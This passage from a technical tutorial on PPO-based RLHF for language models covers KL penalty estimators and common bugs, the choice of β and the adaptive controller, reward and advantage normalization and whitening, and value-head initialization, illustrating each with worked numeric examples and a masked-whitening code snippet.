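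The logits for 1,024 completions of 24 tokens would fill about 5 gigabytes per model at 32-bit precision, but the program can limit memory use by processing a few completions at a time and keeping one number per token. For larger models, *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models* (2026) approximates the sum from the most probable tokens and closely tracks the exact value. For a first PPO implementation, using $k_1$ in the reward is simpler, and $D_t$ is most useful as a low-noise metric to log.

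### Sign errors

A penalty with the wrong sign rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model. The total reward and the KL divergence then rise together, which can look like fast learning until someone reads the samples. The error is easy to copy from published work. The plus sign in the 2023 post must be a mistake in the text, since training code that added the penalty would hardly have matched OpenAI's learning curves. In the appendix to *SeRL* (2025), a paper on training language models with little data, the printed formulas for $k_1$ and $k_3$ invert the ratio. In the three-token example, the inverted $k_1$ averages −0.0291, which a student would probably notice. The inverted $k_3$ averages 0.0351 and is never negative, so its value doesn't reveal the error.

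The first rollout can't reveal a sign error in the KL penalty because every log-ratio is zero, but a test with made-up numbers can. If a token's log-probability is −1.0 under the policy and −2.0 under the reference model, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the token's reward must be −0.1 before any score is added.

### Counting the penalty twice

Libraries often have separate switches for a KL penalty in the reward and one in the loss, so users can turn on both. The effect depends on the estimators. In the three-token example, combining $k_1$ in the reward with $k_2$ in the loss exactly doubles the penalty's gradient, and using $k_3$ in the loss instead nearly doubles it. Adding $k_1$ to the loss doesn't change the average gradient on the first step. Using $k_3$ in both places counts the penalty only once, because the reward and loss terms each supply one half of the product rule, and together they give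 the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues found that this worked better than $k_3$ in the loss alone for Qwen2.5-7B at $\beta = 0.1$.

An implementation can also apply the KL penalty twice in the reward, by subtracting the completion's total penalty from the score and then subtracting each token's share. If the penalty is applied only once, the per-token rewards of a completion, summed before any whitening, should equal the score minus $\beta$ times the sum of $k_1$.

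### A reference model that moves

The reference model has to keep its starting weights for the whole run. In Python, `ref_model = policy` only gives the same model a second name, so the KL divergence stays at exactly zero and the penalty disappears. Detaching the weights isn't enough, because a detached tensor shares its memory with the original and the optimizer changes that memory in place. TorchRL, a PyTorch reinforcement learning library, both detaches and clones the weights. In a small exercise, `copy.deepcopy(policy)` also makes an independent copy.

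Even when the reference model is a separate copy of the policy, it can change during training if its parameters are in the optimizer and a KL term in the loss passes gradients to it. With $k_1$ in the loss, gradient descent raises the reference model's probability for the tokens the policy samples. The logged divergence then shrinks while the policy drifts from the original model, so the penalty appears to work well. Computing the reference log-probabilities under `torch.no_grad()` prevents this.

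Another version of the mistake is to refresh the reference model at every rollout, which confuses it with the old policy. The penalty then limits how far the policy moves in one rollout but not how far it moves in total. The 2023 post makes this confusion more likely by describing the controller's KL as the divergence from the "previous policy".

Two checks cover these cases. On the first rollout, every log-ratio should be zero up to rounding, and after the first update some should be nonzero. The reference model's log-probabilities for a fixed sentence should be the same at the start and end of training.

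### Choosing β

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is needed to offset each unit of divergence. The optimal policy weights each completion's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.15$, scoring one point higher than another completion multiplies a completion's relative probability by $e^{6.67}$, or about 790. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is 2.7.

In the exercise that counts full stops, each extra full stop earns one point. Suppose GPT-2 gives the full stop a probability of 5 percent at some position. If we ignore any effect on later tokens, the best policy would raise this to about 13 percent at $\beta = 1$ and to 98 percent at $\beta = 0.15$. A page of punctuation at the lower value is therefore the expected result of optimizing the objective and doesn't indicate a bug.

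Because only $r/\beta$ matters, a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward. The values in this section, from 0.001 to 1, suggest a range to search but can't be used to rank set-ups. A sensible search is to vary $\beta$ by factors of about three, plot the score against KL per completion and compare samples at each setting. If $\beta$ is too large, the score and the samples barely change. If it is too small, the score keeps rising while the text gets worse, as in the over-optimized 1-billion-parameter summarization runs.

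Many recent projects have dropped the penalty. Lambert's *Lecture 10* gives GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as examples of training without a KL term. In a project that Lambert worked on, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set $\beta$ to zero. Shah and colleagues also got their best result on a code-reasoning task with no penalty, though a penalty of 0.005 prevented instability in runs where the sampler lagged several updates behind the trainer. Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check. Lambert considers rewards based on such checks much less prone to over-optimization than learned reward models, so these results are weak grounds for leaving the penalty out of an RLHF exercise.

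### The adaptive controller

Ziegler and colleagues didn't keep $\beta$ fixed. They chose a target for the KL divergence and let a controller adjust $\beta$ after each batch, so that runs with different random seeds would end up at a similar distance from the reference model. The update in the 2023 reproduction is

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\left(1 + \frac{n}{H}\,\text{clip}\!\left(\frac{\text{KL}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right)\right)$$

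where $n$ is the number of completions in the batch and $H$ is a horizon that sets the speed. For the style tasks, $\beta$ started at 0.15, the target was 6 per completion and the horizon was 10,000. The documentation of PyTorch's version gives the direction in words. A divergence above the target raises $\beta$ and pulls the policy back, and one below it lowers $\beta$ and lets the policy move further.

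The controller changes $\beta$ slowly. The clip limits the error to 20 percent, so with a batch of 512 completions $\beta$ changes by at most $0.2 \times 512/10{,}000$, or about 1 percent, per batch. Doubling it takes at least 68 batches, or about 35,000 completions. Lambert's version of the formula uses a gain of 0.1 in place of $n/H$, which allows a change of 2 percent per update, about the same as with a batch of 1,024. Because of the clip, $\beta$ rises by the same percentage for any divergence above 7.2. In one run with a larger GPT-2 and PyTorch's Adam, Huang and colleagues saw the KL divergence reach 17.5, and a controller with these settings would still have raised $\beta$ by about 1 percent per batch of 512.

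At the start of training the divergence is zero, so the controller begins by lowering $\beta$. If the divergence stayed below 4.8 for the first 100 batches of 512, $\beta$ would fall from 0.15 to 0.054. In a classroom run of 50 batches of 256, $\beta$ can't rise by more than 29 percent or fall by more than 23 percent. For a run this short, a fixed $\beta$ is easier to interpret and works almost as well. Current practice has also moved toward a fixed $\beta$, and Lambert notes that Hugging Face deleted the controller when it rewrote its TRL library.

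Over a long run, the controller can also hide bugs. If the program counts the penalty twice, the divergence falls below the target and the controller slowly lowers $\beta$ until this roughly offsets the double counting. If the program passes the KL per token instead of per completion, a 24-token completion at the target gives a value of 0.25, and $\beta$ shrinks at the maximum rate. If the penalty has the wrong sign, a divergence above the target makes the controller raise $\beta$, which increases the reward for drifting. Plotting $\beta$ beside the KL divergence exposes all three bugs, because $\beta$ keeps moving in one direction long after it should have settled.

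## Reward scale, normalization and whitening

The default KL coefficient is 0.05 in Hugging Face's PPO Trainer and 0.001 in verl's *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* documentation, but you can't tell from this fifty-fold difference which program keeps its policy closer to the reference model unless you also know the scale of the scores. Most PPO code also rescales some quantity between the reward model and the loss, and two rescaling steps with almost the same formula can differ in whether they change the strength of the KL penalty.

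### Four operations that look alike

In the table, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of whatever array the program is normalizing. Each completion has one score, but each token has its own reward and advantage.

| Operation | Formula | When | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the reward model's gain and bias | $g\,r(x,y) + b$, with $g$ and $b$ constant | Once, before PPO | The ranking of completions, and the objective from one rollout to the next |
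| Rescaling scores | $(r(x,y) - \mu)/\sigma$ or $r(x,y)/\sigma$ | Every rollout, before subtracting the KL penalty | The KL penalty, and the ranking within a rollout |
| Whitening per-token rewards | $(r_t - \mu)/\sigma + \mu$ | After subtracting the KL penalty, before GAE | The mean reward, and the balance between score and penalty |
| Whitening advantages | $(\hat{A}_t - \mu)/\sigma$ | After GAE | The balance between score and penalty, and the value targets if the program has already computed them |

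A program can normalize rewards, advantages, both or neither. *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a training library, lists reward normalization and advantage normalization as separate tricks. *VinePPO* (2024) whitens advantages but leaves rewards unchanged, because a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the scale is already well defined.

### Dividing the score changes β

Suppose a program divides every score by 4 and keeps β fixed. For each completion, the objective becomes

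$$\frac{r(x,y)}{4} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \frac{1}{4}\left[r(x,y) - 4\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

The factor of 1/4 outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best. The expression inside them is the original objective with β multiplied by 4. In general, dividing the score by σ gives an effective coefficient of $\beta_{\text{eff}} = \beta\sigma$ in the original units. Dividing the combined reward by σ scales the score and the penalty equally, so $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ is still β.

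A batch of two completions, each two tokens long, illustrates the difference. Completion A scores 8, and each of its tokens has a log-ratio ($k_1$) of 2. Completion B scores 0, and its log-ratios are 0 because the policy and the reference model give its tokens the same probabilities. With β = 1, the four per-token rewards are −2, 6, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3.

| Treatment | Rewards of A | Rewards of B | Total for A | Total for B |
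|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2, 6 | 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Score divided by 4 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| β multiplied by 4 | −8, 0 | 0, 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Combined rewards whitened, mean kept | 0, 2.67 | 0.67, 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |

Without normalization or whitening, completion A is better than B by 4 points. Dividing the score by 4 or multiplying β by 4 makes B better. The rewards in those two rows differ only by a factor of 4, which advantage whitening would remove. Whitening the combined rewards divides the gap by 3 but keeps A ahead.

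This can be tested in real code. With made-up log-probabilities and all value predictions set to zero, dividing the scores by 4 should produce the same whitened advantages as multiplying β by 4. Log-probabilities from the first rollout would not work, because the penalty is zero there and the test would pass with any scaling.

### Setting the scale before training

A reward model trained on pairs of completions has no natural zero. Its loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss. The size of the differences is less arbitrary, because the loss uses each difference as the log odds that people prefer one completion to the other. A gap of 1 corresponds to a predicted 73 percent chance that people prefer the higher-scoring completion.

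In Huang and colleagues' 2.8-billion-parameter reward models (2024), the mean score on the validation data varied much more across four random seeds than the spread of scores within each model did. The mean was 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 across seeds, while the spread was 1.36, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

OpenAI's 2019 recipe fixed both the mean and the spread. Ziegler and colleagues gave the reward model a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on completions sampled from the starting model. If those completions originally have a mean score of $\mu_D$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_D$, the constants are

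$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma_D}, \qquad b = -\frac{\mu_D}{\sigma_D}$$

If the scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, for example, the gain is 0.25 and the bias is −0.5. Huang and colleagues found in the code that OpenAI normalized the scores before and after training the reward model, and reset the gain to 1 and the bias to 0 before measuring the mean and standard deviation. A program that skips the reset measures scores it has already normalized, so it computes the wrong gain and bias.

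The fixed scale mattered most in the runs that collected human labels during PPO. Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times in each of these runs, starting each time from a new random output layer. Without normalization, every retraining could have changed the effective β.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and they mention no adjustment to the variance. The 2024 reproduction did the same, storing the mean score as a bias in the reward head. The sign of this bias is easy to get wrong. It has to be minus the mean, because a linear layer adds its bias.

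Shifting every score by a constant $b$ can't change the optimal policy, because the factor $e^{b/\beta}$ is the same for every completion and cancels. The shift does affect the value head's initial error and how severely a fixed score of −1 penalizes unfinished text.

Without variance normalization, the same β can have different effects with different reward models. In the 2024 runs, β was always 0.05, but the standard deviation of the scores on the validation data was 1.66 for the 1-billion-parameter reward model, 1.36 for the 2.8-billion one and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion one. Relative to that spread, the penalty was about 40 percent stronger for the 2.8-billion model than for the 6.9-billion one. This doesn't explain why only the smallest policies over-optimized, since their reward model's standard deviation falls between the other two.

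The 2019 recipe is easier for a student to use. It needs no reference texts, only a few hundred completions from the starting model, and it works for any scoring function whose scores vary. Once the constants are frozen, β has the same meaning throughout the run.

### Rescaling scores during training

Many programs recompute the reward normalization during training. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) reports that most open-source PPO code normalizes the scores of new completions to mean 0 and variance 1 before subtracting the KL penalty. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) normalized rewards with a running mean and standard deviation for models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and kept the KL coefficient at 0.05.

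With this kind of rescaling, a constant β doesn't give a constant trade-off. As the policy settles on one style, its completions tend to get more similar scores. If the standard deviation of those scores falls from 1 to 0.5, the rescaling doubles the scores and halves $\beta_{\text{eff}}$, so the penalty weakens as the policy narrows. A standard deviation computed over the whole run so far changes more slowly, but using it doesn't remove the effect.

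Rescaling also distorts the learning curve. If the program subtracts each rollout's mean score before plotting, the plotted average is always zero, however much the policy improves, and students may conclude that nothing is being learned. Plotting the raw score avoids this. Hugging Face's trainer logs the score, the KL divergence and the combined reward separately, so users can see which is changing.

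One reason to rescale anyway is that a learned reward model's scores have no upper limit. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) normalizes them within each group of completions for this reason. Together with a small KL penalty and a sequence-level loss, the normalization extended stable training of a 7-billion-parameter model from 350 steps to 950. The comparison tested all three changes together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of normalization.

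Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested the treatments more separately in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model to be helpful and harmless, and compared runs by reward, response length, perplexity and KL divergence. Their version of reward scaling divides each score by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of past rewards. It made no visible difference to training, whereas reward scaling had made a clear difference in the 2020 experiments on simulated robots.

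One possible reason for the null result is that these runs appear to have had no KL penalty, which Zheng and colleagues introduce in a later comparison. Without the penalty, scaling the reward can't change the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and advantage whitening and the Adam optimizer cancel most of the scaling's other effects.

Zheng and colleagues also normalized the scores and clipped them to a range from −δ to δ. Unlike a change of units, clipping makes all scores beyond a limit equal, so the policy gains nothing from raising a score that is already above the upper limit. At δ = 0.3, the tightest setting they discuss, about 76 percent of normally distributed scores would be clipped, and the policy would learn little more than whether a completion was above or below average. This setting kept training stable for a while, but the metrics kept drifting upward, which they took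 as a sign that the policy would collapse in a longer run. Looser limits led to higher rewards late in training, though not necessarily to text that people preferred.

Normalizing and clipping the advantages had similar effects. Zheng and colleagues recommend controlling instability through the rewards instead, and advise against combining treatments because they found that operations on the advantages and on the value function conflicted. However, two combinations did converge in their experiments. One used reward scaling with value clipping, and the other normalized and clipped both rewards and advantages.

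A KL penalty did more for long-term stability than any of these treatments. The paper's final recipe, PPO-max, normalizes and clips the scores using historical statistics, then subtracts the penalty. It trained stably for 10,000 steps. Because PPO-max subtracts the penalty after normalizing the scores, $\beta_{\text{eff}}$ depends on the history of the scores. The paper compares single training curves and reports no repeated seeds for them, so small differences between settings are weak evidence.

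### Whitening per-token rewards

OpenAI's 2019 code whitens the rewards after combining the score with the KL penalty. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and then adds the mean back, an option that the code calls `shift_mean=False`. The result is

$$r'_t = \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu = \frac{r_t}{\sigma} + \mu\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)$$

The 2023 post by Huang and colleagues includes an example with nine rewards ranging from 1.2 to 2.0. Whitening widens the range to 0.05–3.15 but leaves the mean at 1.6.

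Reward whitening keeps the mean because subtracting it would influence how long completions are. Subtracting the mean $\mu$ from every reward lowers the total for a completion of $n$ tokens by $n\mu$. This encourages the policy to stop early if $\mu$ is positive and to continue if it is negative. Subtracting the mean of the advantages doesn't cause this problem, because it happens after GAE and no longer adds up over the completion.

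Adding the mean back removes only part of the effect, because every token's reward still includes the constant $\mu(1 - 1/\sigma)$. In the two-completion example, B's tokens had zero reward before whitening and have 0.67 each after it. If instead every completion in a batch has 30 tokens and a score of 3, with negligible penalties, the mean reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.54. The constant then subtracts 0.086 from each token's reward. Writing ten more tokens would lower the total reward by the equivalent of 0.46 points of the original score, compared with a full point without adding the mean back. Dividing by σ alone would avoid the constant.

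In OpenAI's style tasks the constant was harmless, because PPO trained on exactly 24 tokens per completion. Summaries vary in length, however, and in 2024 Huang and colleagues trained summarization models with and without reward whitening. The models trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries, and GPT-3.5, the judge, chose them less often over the human-written references. Among summaries of similar length relative to the reference, the two sets of models did about equally well.

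Whitening seems to have mainly changed the length of the models' summaries. The paper doesn't explain why. The constant left over from whitening would favor shorter summaries, since PPO had raised the scores well above zero and a single large reward among some 30 to 50 tokens gives a standard deviation below 1. Nobody has tested this explanation by dividing the rewards by σ alone. It is also unclear whether the shorter summaries were worse, since the judge may have preferred longer ones either because it was biased toward long text or because they contained more information.

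Advantage whitening comes later and removes any common factor, so reward whitening can affect the policy only through this constant and through the value head, which has to predict the rescaled rewards. The benefit is modest, and reward whitening adds another source of bugs. Hugging Face's trainer leaves it off by default, and a first implementation can do the same.

### Whitening advantages

Advantage whitening is much more common, and Lambert justifies it as a way to keep the size of the gradient stable. Without it, a batch with unusually high or low rewards can produce an outsized update. If the value head's predictions are all too low by the same amount, every advantage is too large, and whitening also corrects this by subtracting the mean.

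Subtracting a constant from all advantages doesn't bias the first gradient step, because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero under the current policy. If the KL penalty is part of the reward, dividing by σ doesn't change the trade-off with the reference model either. The algorithm in *REINFORCE++* (2025), which has no value head, also subtracts the penalty from the score before normalizing the result over the whole batch.

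If the penalty is in the loss, as in GRPO, normalization does change the trade-off. It divides the advantages by σ but leaves the KL term unchanged, so the effective coefficient is again βσ and varies from batch to batch. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this effect for normalized rewards, where dividing by the standard deviation changes the temperature of the optimal policy. A β tuned with the penalty in the reward therefore may not work when the penalty is moved to the loss.

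The value head must learn from the original advantages, so the program has to compute the value targets before whitening. Lambert recommends monitoring the advantages' mean and standard deviation. These are informative only if the program logs them before whitening, which sets them to 0 and 1.

### Errors in the mean and standard deviation

The most common mistake is to include padding when computing the mean and standard deviation used to whiten advantages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a PPO loss for language models that calls `advantages.mean()` and `advantages.std()` on the whole array, with no mask. This is correct only if all completions have the same length. Suppose a fifth of the array holds real tokens and the rest holds zeros, and the real tokens' advantages have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The whole array then has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation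 of 0.49. After whitening with these values, the real tokens' advantages have a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 2.04 instead of 0 and 1, and both values change with the amount of padding.

The following version of OpenAI's function takes the completion mask into account:

```python
def masked_whiten(x, mask, shift_mean=True):
    n = mask.sum()
    mean = (x * mask).sum() / n
    var = ((x - mean) ** 2 * mask).sum() / n
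    out = (x - mean) * torch.rsqrt(var + 1e-8)
    if not shift_mean:
        out = out + mean
    return out * mask
```

Multiplying by the mask in the last line matters as much as using the masked statistics. Without it, padding that had a reward of 0 would receive the constant from the previous formula, and GAE would carry that reward back into the completion. A reader suggests in a comment under the 2023 post dividing by `rsqrt`, but `rsqrt` is already one divided by the square root, so this would multiply the values by their standard deviation.

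**Small minibatches** make the statistics noisy. For normally distributed scores, the relative error of a standard deviation estimated from $n$ completions is about $1/\sqrt{2(n-1)}$, which is 27 percent for 8, 9 percent for 64 and 2 percent for 1,024. Counting tokens instead of completions overstates the sample size, because the advantages within a completion depend on the same final score. *REINFORCE++* describes the mean and standard deviation as stable for batches of about 1,024 or more.

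OpenAI's code whitened advantages separately in each minibatch, but it used one minibatch per epoch, so this was the same as whitening them across the whole rollout. An implementation that splits the rollout into several minibatches should whiten the advantages before splitting. The worst case is a program that processes one completion at a time to save memory and whitens inside that loop. Each completion's advantages then average zero regardless of its score, which removes most of the information about which completions were better.

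When all the scores in a batch are nearly equal, their standard deviation is close to zero. This can easily happen in an exercise that scores completions by their number of full stops, if no completion in a small batch contains one. The remaining variation comes from the KL penalty and the value head's errors, and whitening scales it up to the size of a normal learning signal. The policy then gets a full-sized update that has little to do with the task. Lambert also lists groups with zero standard deviation as a cause of NaN advantages in GRPO.

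Adding a small number to the denominator prevents division by zero, but where it is added determines how much the scores can be magnified. OpenAI's code adds $10^{-8}$ to the variance, which limits the magnification to a factor of 10,000. Adding the same number to the standard deviation allows a factor of 100 million. Neither prevents the NaN that PyTorch's default `std()` returns for a batch of one score. It is safer to log the standard deviation before whitening and to skip the division when it falls below a threshold that is meaningful for the task.

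Students who compare their numbers with OpenAI's may also notice a small mismatch in the variance, because TensorFlow divides the sum of squared deviations by $n$ and PyTorch by default divides by $n-1$. For the nine rewards in the 2023 post, the variance is 0.0667 in TensorFlow and 0.0750 in PyTorch, and the lowest whitened reward is 0.05 and 0.14, respectively. The standard deviations differ by 6 percent at $n = 9$ but by only 0.002 percent for 1,024 completions of 24 tokens. Passing `unbiased=False` in PyTorch makes the two libraries agree, which matters in practice only for an exact reproduction.

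### Toy rewards on the wrong scale

Scale causes the most trouble with hand-written rewards, because nothing has normalized them. A reward for full stops in a 24-token completion could be their number, their share of the tokens, or that share as a percentage. All three rank completions identically. In the table, β is 0.15 throughout, and the effective β is in units of one full stop. The last column extends the earlier example, in which GPT-2 gives the full stop a probability of 5 percent.

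| Reward | Value of one full stop | Effective β | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 0.042 | 3.6 | 6.5% |
| Number | 1 | 0.15 | 98% |
| Percentage | 4.2 | 0.036 | nearly 100% |

If the reward is the share, even a correct implementation would barely change the text, and the student might spend hours looking for a bug in PPO. If the reward is the percentage, the KL penalty is too weak to matter, so you can't tell from the run whether the KL code works.

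Normalizing on the starting model's completions makes the three versions equivalent, but it doesn't limit how far the reward can rise. If each of the 24 tokens independently has a 5 percent chance of being a full stop, the count has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of about 1.1. A completion made entirely of full stops is then 21 standard deviations above the mean. Its log-ratio would be about 72, or 3.0 per token, so the penalty outweighs the extra reward only if β is above roughly 0.3. A student who wants readable text can raise β above that value, or cap the count at two or three so that further full stops add no reward.

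## Initializing and training the value head

Even well-scaled rewards affect the policy only through advantages, which depend on the value head's predictions. PPO uses these predictions from the first rollout, but the value head often starts untrained, unlike the other models in the loop.

### What the value head has to predict

At each position, the correct prediction is the average reward still to come if the policy continues from the text so far:

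$$V^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k \,\Big|\, s_t\right]$$

As long as the KL penalties are small, the value head should predict roughly the expected final score. Before the first token, this expectation depends only on the prompt, so a low score gives a less negative advantage on a prompt where low scores are normal. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a 35-billion-parameter reasoning model whose wrong answers all score −1. In long wrong answers, the average advantage stayed near zero on hard problems and below −1 on easy ones.

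Let $e_t$ be the value head's error at position $t$, its prediction minus the correct value. Putting these errors through GAE with γ = 1 changes the advantage by

$$\Delta\hat{A}_t = -e_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}e_{t+l}$$

The first term is fixed before the policy picks token $t$, so it shifts the advantage of every possible token by the same amount. This adds noise but doesn't bias the gradient. The sum depends on the text that follows, so it can wrongly make one token look better than another. At λ = 1 the sum disappears. At λ = 0.95 its weights add up to 0.69 for the first token of a 24-token response and 0.93 for the first token of a 53-token response.

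### The first update with all predictions at zero

OpenAI's 2019 code starts the value head with all weights and the bias at zero, as the 2023 post by Huang and colleagues notes. On the first rollout the KL penalties are zero too, so the only nonzero quantity in GAE is the final score $R$. The last token's advantage is $R$, and each step back multiplies it by λ:

$$\hat{A}_t = \lambda^{T-t}R$$

With λ = 0.95, the first token's advantage is $0.95^{T-1}R$, which is 0.31 of the score for a 24-token completion and 0.07 for a 53-token one. Every token's advantage has the correct sign, but the early tokens get a weak signal.

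The value targets shrink in the same way, because they equal the advantages when the old predictions are zero. The first token's target is 0.31$R$ when it should be $R$. Later rollouts correct this, since each one carries the predictions near the end a little further back. Suppose every completion scores $R$ and the value head fits its targets exactly after each rollout. The first token's target, as a share of $R$, is then:

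| Rollout | 24 tokens | 53 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The number of rollouts needed grows roughly as $(1-\lambda)T$, which is about 1 for 24 tokens, 3 for 53 and 400 for 8,000. A real value head takes longer because it doesn't fit its targets exactly, but the relative sizes of these numbers explain why the delay hardly matters for short movie reviews and can ruin a run on long mathematical reasoning.

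Zero predictions also affect whether the model learns to stop early when completions vary in length. Suppose two completions both score 1, but one stops at its fifth token and the other continues to its twenty-fourth. The short one's EOS token gets an advantage of 1, while the long one's fifth token gets 0.95¹⁹, or 0.38. The update therefore favors stopping, although neither completion was better. If the scores are negative, it favors continuing. OpenAI's style runs avoided this problem because PPO trained on exactly 24 tokens, and because the reward model's scores averaged zero on the starting model's text, which made zero the correct average prediction.

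A reward that counts full stops doesn't average zero. If the starting model writes 1.2 full stops per completion on average, setting the value head's bias to 1.2 instead of 0 centers the rewards in the first rollout. The advantages become $\lambda^{T-t}(R - 1.2)$, so completions with fewer full stops than average get negative advantages.

### A random head, and why reward models have one

A randomly initialized value head makes a different prediction at every token, so GAE computes a nonzero temporal-difference error at every step, even without a reward. The size of this noise depends on the initial weights. If the 768 entries of GPT-2's hidden state have unit variance and the weights have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{769}$, or 0.036, the predictions have a standard deviation of about 1. Scores normalized to unit variance contribute a standard deviation of only 0.31 to the first of 24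 advantages, about a third of the noise. PyTorch's default linear layer starts with smaller weights, which under the same assumption give predictions with a standard deviation of about 0.6.

OpenAI initialized the reward head's weights with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the size of the hidden state. Random weights are harmless there because nothing depends on the reward model's scores until its training has finished. Zero weights would have broken the 2019 recipe, which normalizes the scores once before training by dividing them by their standard deviation, because that would be zero if every score were zero. The value head doesn't need this normalization, and PPO uses its outputs immediately, so it makes sense to start it at zero.

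Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 paper gives $1/(d+1)$ for initializing the reward head's weights. Huang and colleagues call this a typo because the code uses $1/\sqrt{d+1}$. The two values agree if the paper's is a variance and the code's is a standard deviation. Using the paper's value as the standard deviation would make the initial weights about 28 times too small for GPT-2.

For a value head, very small weights are an advantage. Shen and colleagues tried four initial scales while training a value network with a hidden size of 2,048 to predict final rewards of 1 or −1:

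| Standard deviation of initial weights | Loss, first 20 steps | Loss, last 20 steps | Gradient norm, first 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 17.5 |
| $1/2049$ | 0.45 | 0.21 | 4.3 |
| $0.1/2049$ | 0.47 | 0.23 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 5.8 |

The loss is half the squared error, so a network that always predicted zero would have a loss of 0.5. At 0.01, the value network had a higher loss than that for its first 20 steps. The results for the other three settings are too close to rank, and even the network that started worst had nearly caught up after 342 steps. In PPO, the value head gets this time to catch up only if it trains before the policy does.

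### Starting from the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues used a separate value network and initialized it with the reward model's weights, as did the 2024 reproduction. This is a natural choice because both models read a text and output a number related to its quality. Huang and colleagues say this initialization can greatly improve the first gradients and reduce the policy's drift, but they cite earlier work for the claim and ran no comparison of their own.

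The trouble is that a reward model's outputs before the end of a text have no defined meaning. If the outputs for "leave me alone?" from the section on padding serve as the initial value predictions, GAE with λ = 0.95 and no KL penalty gives:

| Token | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction before the token | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 |
| Advantage | 4.91 | 4.44 | 2.46 | 0.41 |

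A summary with a modest score of 0.65 gets advantages of nearly 5, and they grow toward the start of the text.

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) observed the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to solve competition mathematics with long written reasoning. Its answers became much shorter as soon as PPO began, and its accuracy fell. They attribute this to the large advantages of early tokens, which they argue make the policy favor short answers.

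An error in the prediction before a token applies equally to stopping and continuing, so the difference between them comes from the later predictions. Suppose the summary above could have stopped right after "leave" with the same score of 0.65. The EOS token there would have had an advantage of 0.65 + 4.63 = 5.28, compared with 4.91 for continuing with "me". Continuing has the lower advantage because it mixes in later predictions that are too low, while stopping gets the whole score at once. The gap is only 0.37 over three more words, but over thousands of tokens the low predictions replace nearly all of the score.

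This may be why the same initialization did no visible damage in the summarization runs, where completions had at most 53 tokens and PPO made the summaries longer.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) provides the best direct evidence for initializing the value network from the reward model rather than the supervised model. The network initialized from the reward model had higher losses for a few iterations, but after about 20 its losses were consistently lower, and the policy reached higher rewards. InternLM2's team discarded the reward model's output layer, so the value network kept its features without its misleading outputs. Zheng and colleagues compared the same two starting points with 7-billion-parameter models and found that both converged to similar results. Neither comparison is conclusive, because higher reward isn't the same as better text and Zheng and colleagues report single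 runs.

A classroom exercise that uses a rule-based reward or a sentiment classifier has no suitable reward model to copy weights from, so the options are to initialize the value head with zeros or to use a warmed-up head.

### Warming up the value head

Warming up the value head means training it on completions from the starting policy while the policy stays fixed. InternLM2's team did this for 50 iterations. Zheng and colleagues found that it made early PPO training steadier, and they recommend it in place of the usual learning-rate warm-up.

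A common measure of progress is explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\text{Var}(G - V)}{\text{Var}(G)}$$

where $G$ is the reward that actually followed. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for any constant prediction and negative when the predictions vary in ways that make matters worse. *T1* (2026), which trained agents to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, reports an explained variance of −33.6 at the start of a run without warm-up. It was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. A run with warm-up settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The two runs also used different rewards, one binary and one with partial credit, so warm-up may not account for the whole gap. But a head of zeros would have started at 0, far above −33.6.

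PPO can work without high explained variance. Near the end of Shen and colleagues' successful runs, it was between 0.31 and 0.67. Explained variance should be computed using the summed rewards as the target, because a target built with λ below 1 includes the value head's own predictions and makes them look more accurate than they are.

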